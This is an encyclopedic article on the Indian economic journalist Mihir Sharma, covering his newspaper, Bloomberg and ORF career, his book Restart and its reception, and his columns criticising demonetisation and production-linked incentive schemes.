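# Mihir Sharma: Career, Books and Columns on India's Economy

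## Education and career in newspapers, at Bloomberg and at the Observer Research Foundation

Mihir Swarup Sharma is an Indian journalist who writes about India's economy and politics and, increasingly, world trade. He is the India columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of Bloomberg News, and a senior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, where he heads the Economy and Growth Programme. He also sits on the editorial board of Business Standard, a financial daily. *Mihir Sharma*, an undated profile from the Hinrich Foundation, a trade philanthropy, has the fullest list of these posts. He wrote *Restart: The Last Chance for the Indian Economy* (2015) and co-edited *What the Economy Needs Now* (2019).

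Sharma studied economics and political science at St Stephen's College in Delhi, the Indian Statistical Institute and Harvard, according to *Mihir S Sharma*, his contributor page at IPS Journal, an international politics magazine. He left academic life without finishing a dissertation. Penguin's *Mihir S Sharma*, his publisher's biography from around the time of *Restart*, says jokingly that he drifted until he found journalism, "the closest thing to paid unemployment in a capitalist society". The Aspen Global Leadership Network's *Mihir Sharma*, an older profile, also says he has considerable experience as a policy economist, but names no employer.

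Most of his writing assumes the reader knows some recent Indian history. In 1991, after four decades of slow, inward-looking growth, India came close to defaulting on its foreign debt, according to a history of the country's rise published by Lynne Rienner. A Congress government, with Manmohan Singh as finance minister, responded by scrapping most of the licences that firms needed to open or expand a factory, cutting tariffs and letting in foreign investors. Sharma judges later governments against these 1991 reforms. In a May 2013 column, according to the summary in Business Standard's archive *Mihir S Sharma*, he warned that failing to sign a trade agreement with the European Union would be "a final betrayal of the principles of 1991". The governments he discusses are usually coalitions. Opposition to Congress had consolidated behind different parties in different states, as a Hoover Institution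 chapter on Indian politics describes, and from 1989 to 2014 no party won a national majority alone. The United Progressive Alliance (UPA), led by Congress with Singh as prime minister, governed from 2004 to 2014. The National Democratic Alliance (NDA), led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), has governed since then under Narendra Modi. The NDA had also held power before 2004, under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and Sharma is referring to that government when he compares the two coalitions in columns from before 2014.

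### The Indian Express and Business Standard

Sharma worked at the Indian Express, a national daily, and then at Business Standard. His role at the Express is unclear, because the Aspen Global Leadership Network describes him as an editor at both papers and IPS Journal describes him as a columnist at both. His editing job at Business Standard is well documented. Penguin says he wrote and edited opinion there, and the Bangalore Literature Festival's *Mihir Sharma* gives his former title as Opinion Editor. None of these profiles gives start or end dates. Aspen's, written after 2015, credits him with "a decade of journalistic experience", which puts his start in journalism roughly in the second half of the 2000s. He won a Sriram Sanlam award for financial journalism while at Business Standard.

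He was writing for Business Standard by the middle of 2012, though this is hard to see in the paper's online archive, where the "updated on" dates are often not publication dates. Business Standard's *Mihir S Sharma*, the part of the archive that covers his earlier work, dates many pieces 2 February 2013, including a review of the film *Shanghai*, which opened in June 2012, and a column on P. Chidambaram's move to the finance ministry that summer. A news report on a visit by Timothy Geithner as US Treasury secretary is dated March 2013, two months after Geithner left that office. Reports on Prime Minister Singh's September 2013 trip to the United States are dated 20 February 2015, when Singh had been out of power for nine months.

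His work in the archive is varied. He reported on diplomacy, citing unnamed sources on a plan to export electricity to Pakistan. He had lunch with the economist Arvind Panagariya for the paper's interview series, profiled the technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani, and reviewed books and films. On 19 August 2013, as Indian markets fell, he wrote a question-and-answer guide explaining why they were falling and how this affected readers.

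He liked that format and used it for a column on a political scandal, *8 Questions for Robert Vadra on his land deals*. Business Standard first published the column on 11 October 2012, though the archive stamp is from April 2014. The news site Rediff ran it on the same day under the title *Mihir S Sharma asks a few questions on l'affaire Vadra*. Arvind Kejriwal, an anti-corruption campaigner who was then entering politics, had accused Vadra, a businessman and the son-in-law of the Congress president Sonia Gandhi, of profiting from improper deals with the property developer DLF. Vadra and DLF denied wrongdoing. Sharma thought one of the transactions looked like "a straightforward sweetheart deal". He asked 34 numbered questions, eight for Vadra, eight for Kejriwal and the rest for DLF, the Haryana state government, a bank, Sonia Gandhi and finally the reader.

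Many of these questions are ones an accountant would ask. Sharma asked how the state-owned Corporation Bank came to lend 79.4 million rupees to a company with paid-up capital of 100,000 rupees. He also asked which price for seven flats was true, the 10,000 rupees a square foot that DLF gave or the seventh of that in Vadra's books. He asked Kejriwal what statute anyone had broken, and why he had left out that the Supreme Court had stayed the court order he was quoting. Sharma wrote that DLF owed the public an answer because it was a listed company, while Vadra did not because he held no public office, though silence would look bad for his family and their party. The column mistakenly gives two locations for the plot that DLF valued at 580 million rupees, Manesar in some questions and Sonepat, a different part of Haryana, in others.

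Another Business Standard article that month, also carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), discussed a column of Sharma's on the affair, apparently this one. It assumed for the sake of argument that nobody had broken the law, and argued that the harm lay in how such deals influence officials. A developer gives a well-connected friend a share of the profit, officials notice who the partner is, and they leave the project alone without being asked. As evidence, the article cited the immediate transfer of Ashok Khemka, a civil servant who had begun to look into the deals. This is a good reply to the demand for a statute, since it describes a kind of corruption that a statute may not reach. Sharma had recognized part of this himself when he asked Kejriwal whether Vadra's closeness to power was enough to explain the deals.

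In July 2013 he turned to a quarrel between two economists. Amartya Sen, who won the Nobel prize for work on welfare and social choice, was in Delhi to launch a book he had written with Jean Drèze. At the launch, which Business Standard covered in *Important to understand how growth happens*, Sen objected to headlines that had him calling growth inadequate. Sharma's interview with him, "There is nothing to panic about growth", has an archive stamp of 24 July, two days after the launch, so it appeared then or slightly earlier. On 25 July Business Standard published Sharma's explainer *Bhagwati versus Sen*, about the attacks on Sen by Jagdish Bhagwati, a trade theorist at Columbia University. (The archive has 28 July for this one, probably because of a later correction about one of Sen's books.)

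Much of the Indian press had treated the quarrel as a proxy for the coming election, with Sen standing for Congress and Bhagwati for Modi. Sharma thought this was silly, noting that an NDA government had given Sen India's highest civilian honour in 1999 and that the UPA had paid for fellowships in Bhagwati's name in 2010. On policy he found "merely a difference in emphasis". Sen argued that growth depends on workers who can learn on the job, which first requires publicly funded health and schooling. Bhagwati argued that deregulation raises incomes, and people then pay for their own health and schooling. Sharma pointed out that both mechanisms can operate at once, so the open question is which works faster. He perhaps understated the gap, since a government with a limited budget has to decide what to fund first, and earlier in the piece he had himself called it "sobering" that academics were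 still divided over how growth happens. He also criticised Bhagwati's attacks as "personal and petty".

### The Bloomberg column

Sharma began writing for Bloomberg between 2015 and 2018. Penguin's biography places him at Business Standard, while several later profiles call him a columnist at Bloomberg View, a name that Bloomberg dropped in 2018. His contributor page at Ideas for India, an economics website, also calls him a Bloomberg View columnist and lists a panel discussion from 29 August 2016 on Modi's first two years. The biography on that page is undated and may have been written after the panel, so 2016 is the likely but not certain starting date.

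The Indian broadcaster NDTV republishes some of the columns on its website, and its list is a fair guide to what he covers. The earliest, from October 2018, is about fuel prices, the falling rupee and the central bank's decision to hold interest rates. Others from the next few months are about Indian airlines' losses and the government's budget figures. In 2022 NDTV ran his columns on state elections, jobs and India's purchases of discounted Russian oil. By 2026 the subjects were more international, including US tariffs, a visit to Delhi by the president of the European Commission and, in April, power cuts in Pakistan. Papers elsewhere have also run the column, including Gulf News (under *Mihir Sharma, Bloomberg*) and the Japan Times (under *Mihir Sharma*).

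Sharma kept writing for Business Standard after he joined Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Mihir S Sharma* lists twenty columns dated between 24 August 2025 and 17 May 2026, or one a fortnight. Half of them name Donald Trump or the US government in the headline or summary. Only one, on migrant workers from Bihar, is chiefly about the economy of an Indian state. Business Standard's list of his 2025 columns includes at least two about artificial intelligence.

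Sharma belongs to the sixth class of the Kamalnayan Bajaj Fellowship, a leadership programme in the Aspen Global Leadership Network. The term "Aspen Fellow" in his recent profile most likely refers to this fellowship.

### The Observer Research Foundation

ORF dates from 1990. By its own account, reproduced in Policy Commons' *Observer Research Foundation*, it brought economists and policymakers together to set out an agenda for India's economic reforms. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a magazine report on the think tank, starts slightly earlier, when Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, decided he wanted his own newspaper after the Indian Express, later Sharma's employer, ran articles accusing Reliance of manipulating its share price and evading duties. Ambani's paper, the *Observer of Business and Politics*, began printing in December 1989.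 Its first editor left within months, and Ambani replaced him with R. K. Mishra, a man he trusted, who became ORF's founding chairman.

ORF describes its work as non-partisan and independent. The foreign donations listed in its *Foreign contributions received* for April 2025 to March 2026 add up to about 295 million rupees, a little over $3 million. About 65 per cent came from the Gates Foundation, with smaller sums from the MacArthur Foundation, Google, the British foreign ministry, the US State Department and others. The Gates Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2024) describes a grant of $2 million over two years for work on health, climate adaptation, women's leadership and digital public infrastructure. ORF received more than that from the foundation in the twelve months to March 2026 alone, so there must be other grants. ORF's list leaves out Indian donors, so it does not show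 how much Reliance or any other domestic company gives.

Some of the older entries in ORF's list matter to readers of Sharma's journalism. Facebook's Indian company paid ORF about 73 million rupees in eleven instalments between September 2019 and December 2022. In a July 2021 Japan Times column, Sharma warned that efforts to rein in American social media companies, including Facebook, could restrict democratic freedoms. Nothing in the list connects the money to him or his programme, and he may well have held the view anyway.

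The Economy and Growth Programme publishes short commentaries and longer papers, mostly by other people. Its page on ORF's site had 139 items in late 2025. Sharma wrote none of the 28 newest, which were largely about tariffs, trade agreements, ports and semiconductors. His output for ORF is small compared with his journalism. In June and October 2020 he published commentaries on India's economy during the pandemic. *Resilient, Inclusive, and Free* (September 2021), a longer report he wrote with Kasliwal and Mukhopadhyay, is about the Indo-Pacific region after Covid. His piece on what India needs for green growth appeared in Hindi on ORF's site in July 2023.

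He has also written for foundations abroad. In the German Marshall Fund's collection *Paths to Post-Pandemic Partnership*, he argued that governments rebuilding the world economy should work through shared norms, regulation and development banks rather than new trade treaties, which would take too long and exclude too many countries. An earlier paper for Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, *India's Coalitions for Change*, examined whether the voters who had elected Modi in 2014 could be brought to support deeper economic reform.

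It is unclear when Sharma joined ORF. A Bangalore Literature Festival profile lists him as a senior fellow at ORF and uses the name Bloomberg View, which suggests that it dates from 2018 or earlier. It does not mention ORF's Economy and Growth Programme, but the German Marshall Fund essay does. The Climate Policy Initiative, a climate finance research group, gives his title as Senior Fellow and Head, Economy and Growth Programme. The Hinrich Foundation's profile also lists him in that role, and it must date from 2019 or later because it includes *What the Economy Needs Now*.

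## Restart and the edited volume: his case for reform

Random House India published Sharma's *Restart* in January 2015, about eight months after Modi took office, while Sharma was still at Business Standard. Its main question is why a country that had grown quickly for two decades had so few factories. Sharma begins his answer with the 1991 reforms, which he thought had hurt Indian manufacturing.

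### The argument about 1991

Sharma disagreed with most of the usual story of India's reforms, which the journalist Vir Sanghvi summarized in his review. In that story, Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and Manmohan Singh freed Indian business in 1991, the country grew richer, and the UPA then wrecked the economy with scandals, indecision and welfare spending. Sharma wrote that Rao "never had an overarching idea of what he intended to do". In his account, Rao was responding to a payments crisis and lost interest in reform once it was over.

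The 1991 reforms freed the markets for products but left controls on the inputs used to make them, which Sharma lists in *Restart* as land, labour, capital and entrepreneurship. A factory owner who wanted to expand still faced expensive land, bad roads and old labour laws, and now had foreign competitors too. The government also devalued the rupee, which should have helped exporters by making Indian goods cheaper abroad. According to Sharma, the devaluation mostly drove out manufacturers who relied on imported supplies, and exports of manufactures hardly rose. Finance, telecoms and software did well because the government had largely left them alone.

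The claim that the reforms destroyed Indian manufacturing is too strong, at least for output. According to a Hoover Institution survey, manufacturing grew by 6.1 per cent a year from 1981–82 to 1988–89 and by 7.0 per cent a year from then until 2006–07. The second period includes a few years before the reforms, but a collapse would still be visible in it. Sharma's claim that the reforms did not produce an East Asian-style industrial boom is better supported. The economist Sudip Chaudhuri (2015) similarly found, in *Premature Deindustrialization in India and Re thinking the Role of Government*, that the reforms had failed to stimulate manufacturing. A participant in the 1991 industrial reforms, writing in a Brookings volume (2018), calls them a "transformational break". That is compatible with Sharma's argument, since the break was in product licensing and he was complaining about land and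 labour.

He also thought the usual account of the UPA's failure was wrong. The rural jobs programme, which many critics blamed for the deficit, had a budget of 330 billion rupees in 2013–14, equal to about 6 per cent of that year's deficit. Private companies had stopped investing. Investment fell from 34 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 30 per cent in 2011–12, and the value of newly announced projects fell from 10–14 per cent of GDP a year in the UPA's first term to 1 per cent by 2013. The government had relied on private partners to build roads and power plants, and many of these projects stalled over land, protests and environmental permits. Sharma blamed the partners as well, and wrote harshly about the airline owner Vijay Mallya's debts and quality failures at the drug maker Ranbaxy.

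### Jobs, trucks and small factories

Sharma wanted factories because so many young people were looking for work. He put the number of new workers at 13 million a year until 2030. In *Beyond the pink press*, the financial writer Vivek Kaul reports the book's calculation that employment had to grow by 3 per cent a year to absorb them, but had grown by 1.6 per cent a year since 1991. With a workforce of a little over 400 million, that meant India was creating about half the jobs it needed. The gap is smaller if the 13 million figure doesn't subtract people who retire.

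Farming could not take the extra workers. It employed 55 per cent of India's workers in the 2011 census, but it produced less than 15 per cent of national output. Shops and odd jobs took in many who left the land, but Sharma thought this work was too insecure to build a life on. He also noted that no country had become prosperous without manufacturing.

He illustrated this with Padrauna, a small town in eastern Uttar Pradesh that used to have several sugar mills. Officials set the price of sugar cane, sometimes far too high and sometimes too low, and the mills failed. At one, the former workers, unpaid for years, still came every day to guard the machinery from thieves. A young man at a tea shop told Sharma that "only jobs matter" and that there would be no factories without electricity. He rode an expensive motorcycle, and Sharma wondered which factory job would satisfy him. Sharma did not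 really answer this question, which is a problem for a plan that depends on millions of people wanting factory work.

His best example of what held factories back is trucking delays. Citing the World Bank, he wrote that Indian truck drivers spent a quarter of their time on the road waiting at tax checkpoints on state borders. Once he added queues at highway tolls, they spent less than 40 per cent of it driving. In a ten-hour day, that is two and a half hours at checkpoints and under four hours of driving. The remaining three and a half hours or more seems too long for toll queues alone, so it probably includes meals and other stops. Removing the checkpoints alone would have cut a ten-hour trip to seven and a half hours, letting the same truck make a third more trips. Sharma also cited a Financial Times report that moving goods around India cost manufacturers more than their workers' wages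 did, so cheap labour could not make up for the expense of transport.

Sharma thought the Indian state interfered too much with private business and was also too small to do its own job. At the Mumbai port, assigning a truck a place to unload could take four or five days. He did not think cutting paperwork would help much there, because the port had too few officials to coordinate the work. He made the same point about roads and passport offices.

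Indian companies also stay small. Sharma cited a World Bank comparison in which the average 35-year-old American firm employed ten times as many people as when it started, while the average Indian firm of that age had lost a quarter of its staff. He blamed much of this on labour laws that made employers "think twice about opening a new wing". He wanted to replace job protection with compulsory severance pay and better social services. The Modi government had so far kept nearly all the old laws and promised that inspectors would file their reports on a website, which he called "classic tinkering".

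The factories he wanted would have to export, because India had more people needing work than customers able to afford the factories' products. He opposed using tariffs or tax holidays to get whole products made in India. Mobile phones, for instance, contain parts from many countries, and he thought India should start by making some of those parts. He thought producers improve only when imports threaten them, and pointed out that India began exporting cars only after it began importing them.

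### The remedies and the "last chance"

Sharma called for five changes. The review in the personal finance magazine Moneylife, Moneylife's *Book Review of 'Restart'*, has more of the detail:

- Free the markets for land, labour, capital and entrepreneurship. Companies would have to buy land on an open market, and India would get a better bankruptcy law.
- Raise more revenue, with a national goods and services tax (GST), fewer income tax loopholes and less undeclared "black money".
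- Spend the revenue on infrastructure, for which users would pay, and less on grand programmes that leak money.
- End the special treatment of farming. Farmers could own more land, sign contracts with large buyers and pay income tax.
- Encourage towns to grow, partly by allowing more floor space on each plot.

Two parts of the book explain the subtitle. The average Indian was 25, ten years younger than the average Chinese person, and Sharma feared that without rapid growth a very large number of people would live "lives of desperation and anger". He also saw a political opening, because economists had agreed on the agenda for decades and the public, for once, wanted radical change. These are reasonable grounds for urgency, since a workforce ages and political openings close, but they do not show that another opening could never come.

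### Reception

*Restart* was one of fifteen contenders for the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award, according to Time's *The 15 Most Influential Business Books of 2015* (2015). Sharma was the only Indian author among them, according to the publisher, cited in domain-b's *Business author Mihir Sharma's Restart* (2015). The prize went to Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, according to McKinsey's *Robots and risk at the Business Book of the Year awards* (2015). The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper that printed an excerpt from *Restart*, calls the book a co-winner of the Tata Literature Live! business book award.

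Most reviewers accepted the diagnosis. Sanghvi found it convincing but worried that the attacks on businessmen and officials would distract readers from the argument. Moneylife called the remedies "incontestable" but disliked the subtitle, pointing out that India had survived many weak governments. It also thought the big cities had plenty of jobs that official data missed, such as those for office boys and junior assistants. This does little to answer Sharma, who knew that people were finding low-paid service jobs but thought they needed better work.

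M. S. Sriram, of the Indian Institute of Management in Bengaluru, agreed that the economy was in a mess but objected to some of Sharma's statistics. Sharma had defended a second Mumbai airport by saying it would destroy only 0.24 per cent of the mangroves in the state of Maharashtra. Sriram (2015), in *Many panic buttons to press*, replied that the loss would be about 1.11 per cent of Mumbai's mangroves, possibly the more relevant figure, and that Sharma had ignored how fragile the coast was. He also disputed Sharma's comparison of suicides among Indian farmers with those in the whole populations of Japan and Bhutan. These are fair criticisms, though Sharma's main argument does not depend on either example. Kaul also found too many generalizations. Outlook's *On A Collapsible Building*, the most hostile review, criticized Sharma for praising Bangladesh's $21 billion in textile exports, against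 India's $12 billion, without mentioning child labour or unsafe factories there.

Several reviewers found the remedies conventional. Sriram thought that, for all Sharma's impatience, they were close to the middle path he criticized. The economic commentator Dhiraj Nayyar (2015), in *Provocateur’s Remedy*, agreed with the free-market prescription but had expected something more original. He asked whether Indian manufacturers might need short-term protection from Chinese competition.

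The Caravan's *Unimaginative Counsel* (2016), which reviewed *Restart* alongside a book by T. N. Ninan, raised the most serious objection to Sharma's programme. The United States built its heavy industry behind high tariffs. Japan's trade ministry made small textile firms merge and steered finance to chosen industries, and Korea and China adapted the method. The reasoning is that new industries learn by producing, and foreign competitors can put them out of business while they are still learning. If this is right, freeing land and labour will not be enough.

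Sharma replies in the book that India had already tried protection, which had failed by the 1970s. The disagreement is about whether the Indian state could support companies and still make them compete. The Caravan agreed with him that the state was overworked and gave in too easily to special interests, which makes The Caravan's own proposal harder to carry out. But a state that weak would also struggle with the land reform and city planning Sharma was asking of it.

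At an Asia Society event in Mumbai on 13 March 2015, Sharma argued for sweeping reform. Sajjid Chinoy, the chief India economist at J.P. Morgan, replied that incremental reform had done more for the economy and lasted longer, according to Vasudev's *Restart* (2015), the society's account of the evening. They agreed that India needed more capacity to put reforms into practice. That month, Penguin published Sharma's 35-page book on the government's new budget. Its title, *The Big Bang That Wasn't* (2015), suggests he was already disappointed.

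### What the Economy Needs Now

Chinoy later contributed to a book that Sharma co-edited. In October 2018, thirteen economists met to put together policy ideas that parties could use in the following year's general election. The Wire's *Raghuram Rajan, 12 Other Economists Release 'Agenda'* lists them, and Sharma is not included. Juggernaut, a Delhi publisher, brought out their papers in 2019 as *What the Economy Needs Now*, edited by Abhijit Banerjee, Gita Gopinath, Raghuram Rajan and Sharma. Sharma wrote none of the fourteen chapters. The editors introduced each paper with a short statement of the problem for general readers, which is the kind of work a former opinion editor would do, but the book does not attribute the statements to individual editors.

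Much of the agenda is close to *Restart*. The economists wanted clearer land titles, lower tariffs and new kinds of labour contract between permanent employment and short-term contract work. They wanted to cut the combined deficit of the central and state governments from above 6.5 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent, and to replace price supports for crops with a fixed cash payment per acre. Only about half of children in class five could read or do maths at the class two level, so the economists' first priority in education was basic literacy and numeracy by class three. In the afterword, reprinted as *Nobel winner Abhijit Banerjee and former RBI chief Raghuram Rajan*, Banerjee and Rajan added paid government internships for people under 26, many of whom spend years taking exams for permanent posts they will never get.

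The two books differ even though Sharma's name is on both. In *Restart* he was scornful of special economic zones, areas where companies get easier rules and better infrastructure. Banerjee and colleagues wanted to revive them, partly to test new labour laws before applying them nationally. They thought India was big enough that it "need not follow the export-led path", although they also wanted higher exports. They started from the fact that India had grown by almost 7 per cent a year for twenty-five years, a much kinder view of the period after 1991 than Sharma took in *Restart*.

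The banker T. C. A. Ranganathan, who reviewed the book after the pandemic began, did not disagree with the essays. He was more struck that economists had thought such a book necessary in a country with such a large and powerful economic bureaucracy.

### The record since 2015

India has adopted some of what Sharma asked for. By 2019 Banerjee and colleagues were counting a national GST and a bankruptcy code among the country's notable reforms. GST removed much of the reason for tax checkpoints at state borders, so the truck example is now partly out of date.

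Official growth has been good, though not better than before. In the Hoover figures, GDP grew by 6.6 per cent a year from 2006–07 to 2014–15 and by 5.7 per cent a year from then until 2022–23, which includes the pandemic. More recent growth has been faster. GDP in July to September 2026 was 7.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). The central bank expects growth of 7.1 per cent for the year to March 2027, according to The Straits Times' *India’s GDP growth beats forecasts as consumers keep spending* (2026).

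Some economists think the older figures are wrong. In *India's 20 years of GDP misestimation* (2026), Anand, Felman and Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, estimated that official statistics overstated growth by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2023. They also found that growth from 2005 to 2011 was 1 to 1.5 points higher than reported, according to The Wire's *New report by economists reveals that India overestimated its annual economic growth*.

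They said the overstatement arose because statisticians, who have little direct data on informal businesses, assumed these were growing like formal ones. That was a bad assumption after 2015, because the withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016, the introduction of GST and the pandemic hurt informal businesses much more than formal ones.

The other reason is the choice of price indexes used to calculate real growth. Statisticians take the growth in the value of output and remove the part due to rising prices, but for many industries they used indexes that follow commodities such as oil. If the value of an industry's output rises by 10 per cent and its own prices rise by 6 per cent, real growth is about 4 per cent. But if cheap oil means the index rises by only 3 per cent, the official figure will be about 7 per cent.

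The prime minister's economic advisory council rejected the estimate, arguing that the paper's correlations were "indistinguishable from noise" (EAC-PM 2026). With few years of data, and each year resembling the one before, a correlation can look strong by chance. This challenges the size of the estimate more than the two reasons behind it. The government had changed its methods in February 2026, and the column *India’s GDP debate*, which disputes the paper's numbers, says the revision dealt with both price indexes and the informal sector. Policy Circle's *India GDP mis-estimation debate deserves a serious hearing* reasonably treats the paper's claim as serious but unsettled. The paper's correction applies to the old method, so it would be wrong to subtract two points from the 2026 growth rates.

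The dispute matters for judging *Restart*. If the paper is right, the economy grew by around 4 per cent a year from 2014–15 to 2022–23, or 34 to 39 per cent over the eight years, rather than the official 56 per cent. The slowdown after the boom years would also be much sharper, which fits Sharma's view that the gains from 1991 had run out, though even 4 per cent growth is far from the ruin he feared.

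Manufacturing has done less well than he hoped. It grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2014–15 to 2022–23 in the Hoover figures, only slightly faster than GDP. The Caravan put manufacturing's share of GDP at just under 17 per cent in 2016. At those growth rates, the share would have risen by less than half a percentage point in eight years, ignoring changes in relative prices.

Evidence on jobs is poorer, and Banerjee and colleagues called the employment data "both low quality and controversial". They pointed instead to the 28 million people who had applied for 90,000 low-level railway jobs, or about 310 for each job. About 45 per cent of the labour force still worked in agriculture by January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Thirty five years after liberalisation* (2026), down from the 55 per cent Sharma took from the 2011 census, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.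 Companies are also still small, and only about 800,000 of India's 63 million enterprises pay into the main retirement fund for employees.

Sharma was therefore mostly right about factories and jobs, but his subtitle was too dramatic. India passed some of his reforms one at a time, as Chinoy had recommended, and kept growing without the large manufacturing sector he thought it needed. By his own count, large numbers of young people will keep joining the workforce until 2030, so India still has the chance he described.

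## Columns on the state, industrial policy and trade

By January 2017, two years after *Restart*, Sharma was describing Modi as a leader who wanted a bigger economic role for the state. His later columns on factory subsidies and tariffs come from the same distrust of governments that try to direct business.

### A statist government

In November 2016 Modi announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender within hours. These notes made up about 86 per cent of the cash in circulation, according to an essay hosted by the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's publicity arm. The government hoped this measure, called demonetisation, would hurt people who kept undeclared "black money" in cash.

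In *Mr Modi brings back the state* (2 January 2017), Sharma described demonetisation as a "statist error" from which Modi had not learnt. In a New Year's Eve speech, Modi had invoked Jayaprakash Narayan, Ram Manohar Lohia and K. Kamaraj, who had little in common except opposition to Indira Gandhi, the Congress prime minister who nationalised India's biggest banks. Sharma found this strange because he thought Modi was imitating her, particularly as she was before 1980. In *Demonetisation's enduring damage* (April 2018), he argued that the measure was still hurting India's monetary stability and criticised both the central bank and the government.

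Sharma returned to the theme in December 2019 with *How CM Modi predicted PM Modi*, a title that refers to Modi's time as chief minister (CM) of Gujarat before 2014. By late 2019 Sharma considered the NDA "resolutely statist" and thought nobody should be surprised that it had not led a market-friendly transformation.

Sharma has been kinder about some of the government's budgets. In January 2019 he warned that the coming one might rely on "bogus numbers", but he called the 2023–24 budget "firm on prudence". A year later he credited the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, with overperforming on the deficit, avoiding pre-election handouts and ending old tax disputes. In December 2022 he welcomed signs that the government was becoming less protectionist. These views are consistent with his calling the government statist, since a government can keep its deficit down while telling companies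 what to make.

Modi's defenders don't accept that he has to choose between the state and the market. Sengupta (2019), in *The Economic Mind of Narendra Modi*, a paper from Sharma's own think tank, argued that the BJP has always looked for an economic method beyond communism and capitalism. *Open* magazine's *Modi in the Marketplace* credited "Modi and Markets" with growth of around 8 per cent and inflation of about 5 per cent, after a period of crony capitalism and high inflation. The Press Information Bureau essay praised demonetisation as a radical act by a leader who was no "plodder". Jaffrelot gave a political explanation for the slow pace of reform as early as October 2014, writing in *Center According to Modi* that the government had chosen gradual change because it needed to protect Modi's supporters.

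Demonetisation did not destroy much black money. People deposited about 99 per cent of the notes by value, according to central bank figures in The Wire, so most people with hidden cash must have found a way to launder it. The wider charge of statism is harder to settle. Sharma himself had asked for GST and the bankruptcy code in *Restart*, so "resolutely statist" was too sweeping in 2019. It became more accurate from 2020, when the government began paying companies to manufacture in India.

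### Industrial policy

The payments are called production-linked incentives (PLIs). A company in one of 14 chosen sectors receives 4 to 6 per cent of its additional sales, according to Counterview (2026). If a phone maker's sales rose from 100 billion rupees to 150 billion, it would get 2 to 3 billion rupees. Counterview was reporting on a World Bank study that calls the scheme a "high-risk bet on manufacturing".

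Sharma attacked the scheme in a 2021 Bloomberg column, which the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard reprinted as *India's new industrial policy is doomed to fail*. He could not work out what the scheme was for. If the aim was jobs, he argued, the money should go to labour-intensive industries such as clothing. If it was independence from China, only sectors that China dominated should get money. If it was advanced technology, private investors were already investing heavily, and he doubted that officials would choose better. He accepted public investment in a few strategic fields, such as electricity storage, but expected the scheme as a whole to fail and to create ties between officials and companies that would be very hard to undo.

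In a November 2022 column on NDTV's site, Sharma wrote that the government had promised aid to makers of specialty steel, with export targets attached, and then taxed exports of the same steel a few months later. He also wrote that an aircraft factory and a chip plant had gone to Gujarat, Modi's home state, instead of Maharashtra, and he suspected that the central government had influenced the choice.

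In *A monster from the past* (March 2023), Sharma argued that a country becomes more productive by using new technology widely, wherever it comes from. He thought India's barriers to imported solar panels, meant to encourage local production, slowed the spread of solar power. He didn't think China could blackmail India by withholding panels, because India could learn to make them if it had to. If the Chinese government wanted to subsidise India's panels in the meantime, he saw no good reason for India to refuse.

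Supporters of industrial policy usually point to East Asia. In *Will industrial policy fail India again?* (2023), Sharma assumed for the sake of argument that it had worked there, and listed seven things it had required:

- A large and expert civil service. Japan's industry ministry, MITI, and its bureaux had over 12,000 staff in 1960, nearly all of them sector specialists. India's commerce and heavy industry ministries have about 400 posts between them.
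- Open policymaking with outside experts. On MITI's energy councils in 1988, industry had 40 per cent of the seats, independent experts had another 40 per cent and the government had just over 5 per cent.
- Influence for foreign companies. After 1965 Japanese firms looked for Korean subcontractors, and their decision to specialise in wigs and plywood there did more for Korean exports than officials in Seoul did.
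- Shared research. Japanese conglomerates split the costs of a chip project, launched in 1975 under MITI's supervision, that took Japan past the United States in semiconductors.
- Workers who change jobs easily. In Korea, 60 per cent of new manufacturing jobs lasted less than a year.
- High savings. Korea kept real interest rates above 10 per cent in the 1970s, which was easier because domestic public debt was only 3 to 4 per cent of GDP.
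- Companies that do not depend on particular politicians. Korea's conglomerates survived the assassination in 1979 of Park Chung-hee, the president who had introduced the policy.

He thought India met very few of these conditions. His point about expertise is strong, although the staff numbers may exaggerate the gap, because the Japanese figure includes associated bureaux and the Indian one seems to cover only the two ministries. East Asian governments created some of the other conditions themselves. MITI organised the chip project, and China's government, by Sharma's own account, keeps savings high through its control of the financial system. A supporter of industrial policy could read these as tasks for the Indian state.

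Khan (2015), in *The Role of Industrial Policy*, made much the same case for state support as The Caravan had in its review of *Restart*, but added that such support works only within what is feasible for a country. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that no two successful countries had identical institutions, so India should adapt the ones it has. It cites research on India's steel industry, which did well just after independence, when the officials in charge understood it, but did worse later. This supports Sharma's first condition but suggests that India could meet it. Other supporters stress timing. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, argued that companies looking for alternatives to China would choose in the next few years, so it was "now or never" for India.

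The government defends the scheme by citing its results. By 30 June 2026, companies in it had invested 2.58 trillion rupees, produced or sold goods worth 23.79 trillion and created 1.46 million direct and indirect jobs, according to the official factsheet in IANS's *PLI framework emerges as one of India's most significant industrial policy interventions* (2026). Mobile phone imports had fallen by nearly 77 per cent. The subsidies had cost only 368 billion rupees, which the government said was because companies have to perform before they are paid.

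NITI Aayog, the government's own policy think tank, found more mixed results. Production had reached 64 per cent of its target and payouts 18.5 per cent of the money set aside (Mondal, *PLI incentive utilisation at low 18.5%*, 2026). Several industries still mainly assembled imported parts (Basu, *PLI’s gains, gaps and unfinished agenda*, 2026). That is a problem for a government that wants self-reliance, but less of one by Sharma's standards, because he had argued in *Restart* that India should not try to make whole products such as phones.

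About a million young people join the workforce every month, so 1.46 million jobs would be enough for only about six weeks of new workers. Some of those jobs would probably have existed without the subsidies.

Exports are better evidence against him. In 2021 he expected the money to go to companies producing for the home market, but according to the factsheet, the scheme has led to 15.53 trillion rupees of exports, equal to about 65 per cent of production. This figure needs some caution, because an earlier report, IANS's *PLI schemes attract Rs 2.4 lakh crore investment, create 14.15 lakh jobs* (2026), gives 15.2 trillion rupees both as the total up to March 2026 and as the amount for the latest year, compared with 6.5 trillion the year before. If both amounts are running totals, the companies exported more in the latest year than in all the earlier years together.

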